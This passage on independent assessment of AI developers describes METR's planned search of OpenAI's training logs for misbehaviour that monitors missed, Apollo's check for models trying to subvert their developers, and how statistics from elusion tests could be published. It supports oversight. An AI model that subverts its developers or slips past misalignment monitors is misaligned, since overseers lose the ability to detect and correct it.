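*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's plan for embedded assessments, which includes a study of this kind. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, "including failures that our existing tests and monitors may have missed". Within agreed limits, it will set its own priorities and run its own searches and experiments. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model, logs from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's misalignment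 monitoring. METR could use the logs and monitoring records to run an elusion test on a random sample of what the monitors did not flag. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a further METR assessment of the monitors, following an earlier stress test.

Apollo Research, another of the assessors, will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Finding no attempts is weak evidence that none occurred unless the reasoning would be detectable, so it makes sense to test the two together.

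Outside reviewers have usually had much less to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's report. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument, but they cannot read the unflagged logs. Five days before METR published that review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the company's terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

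The public may not see all the evidence that assessors can access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research rather than misbehaviour, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions.

The results of an elusion test should be easier to publish. In the patent case, the court ordered Deal Genius to disclose the size of the null set, the size of the sample and the number of relevant documents in the sample. An AI developer could release the same three numbers, along with the definition of an unsafe action that its readers used, without revealing the contents of any log. Outsiders could then calculate how many unsafe sessions the monitor might have missed.
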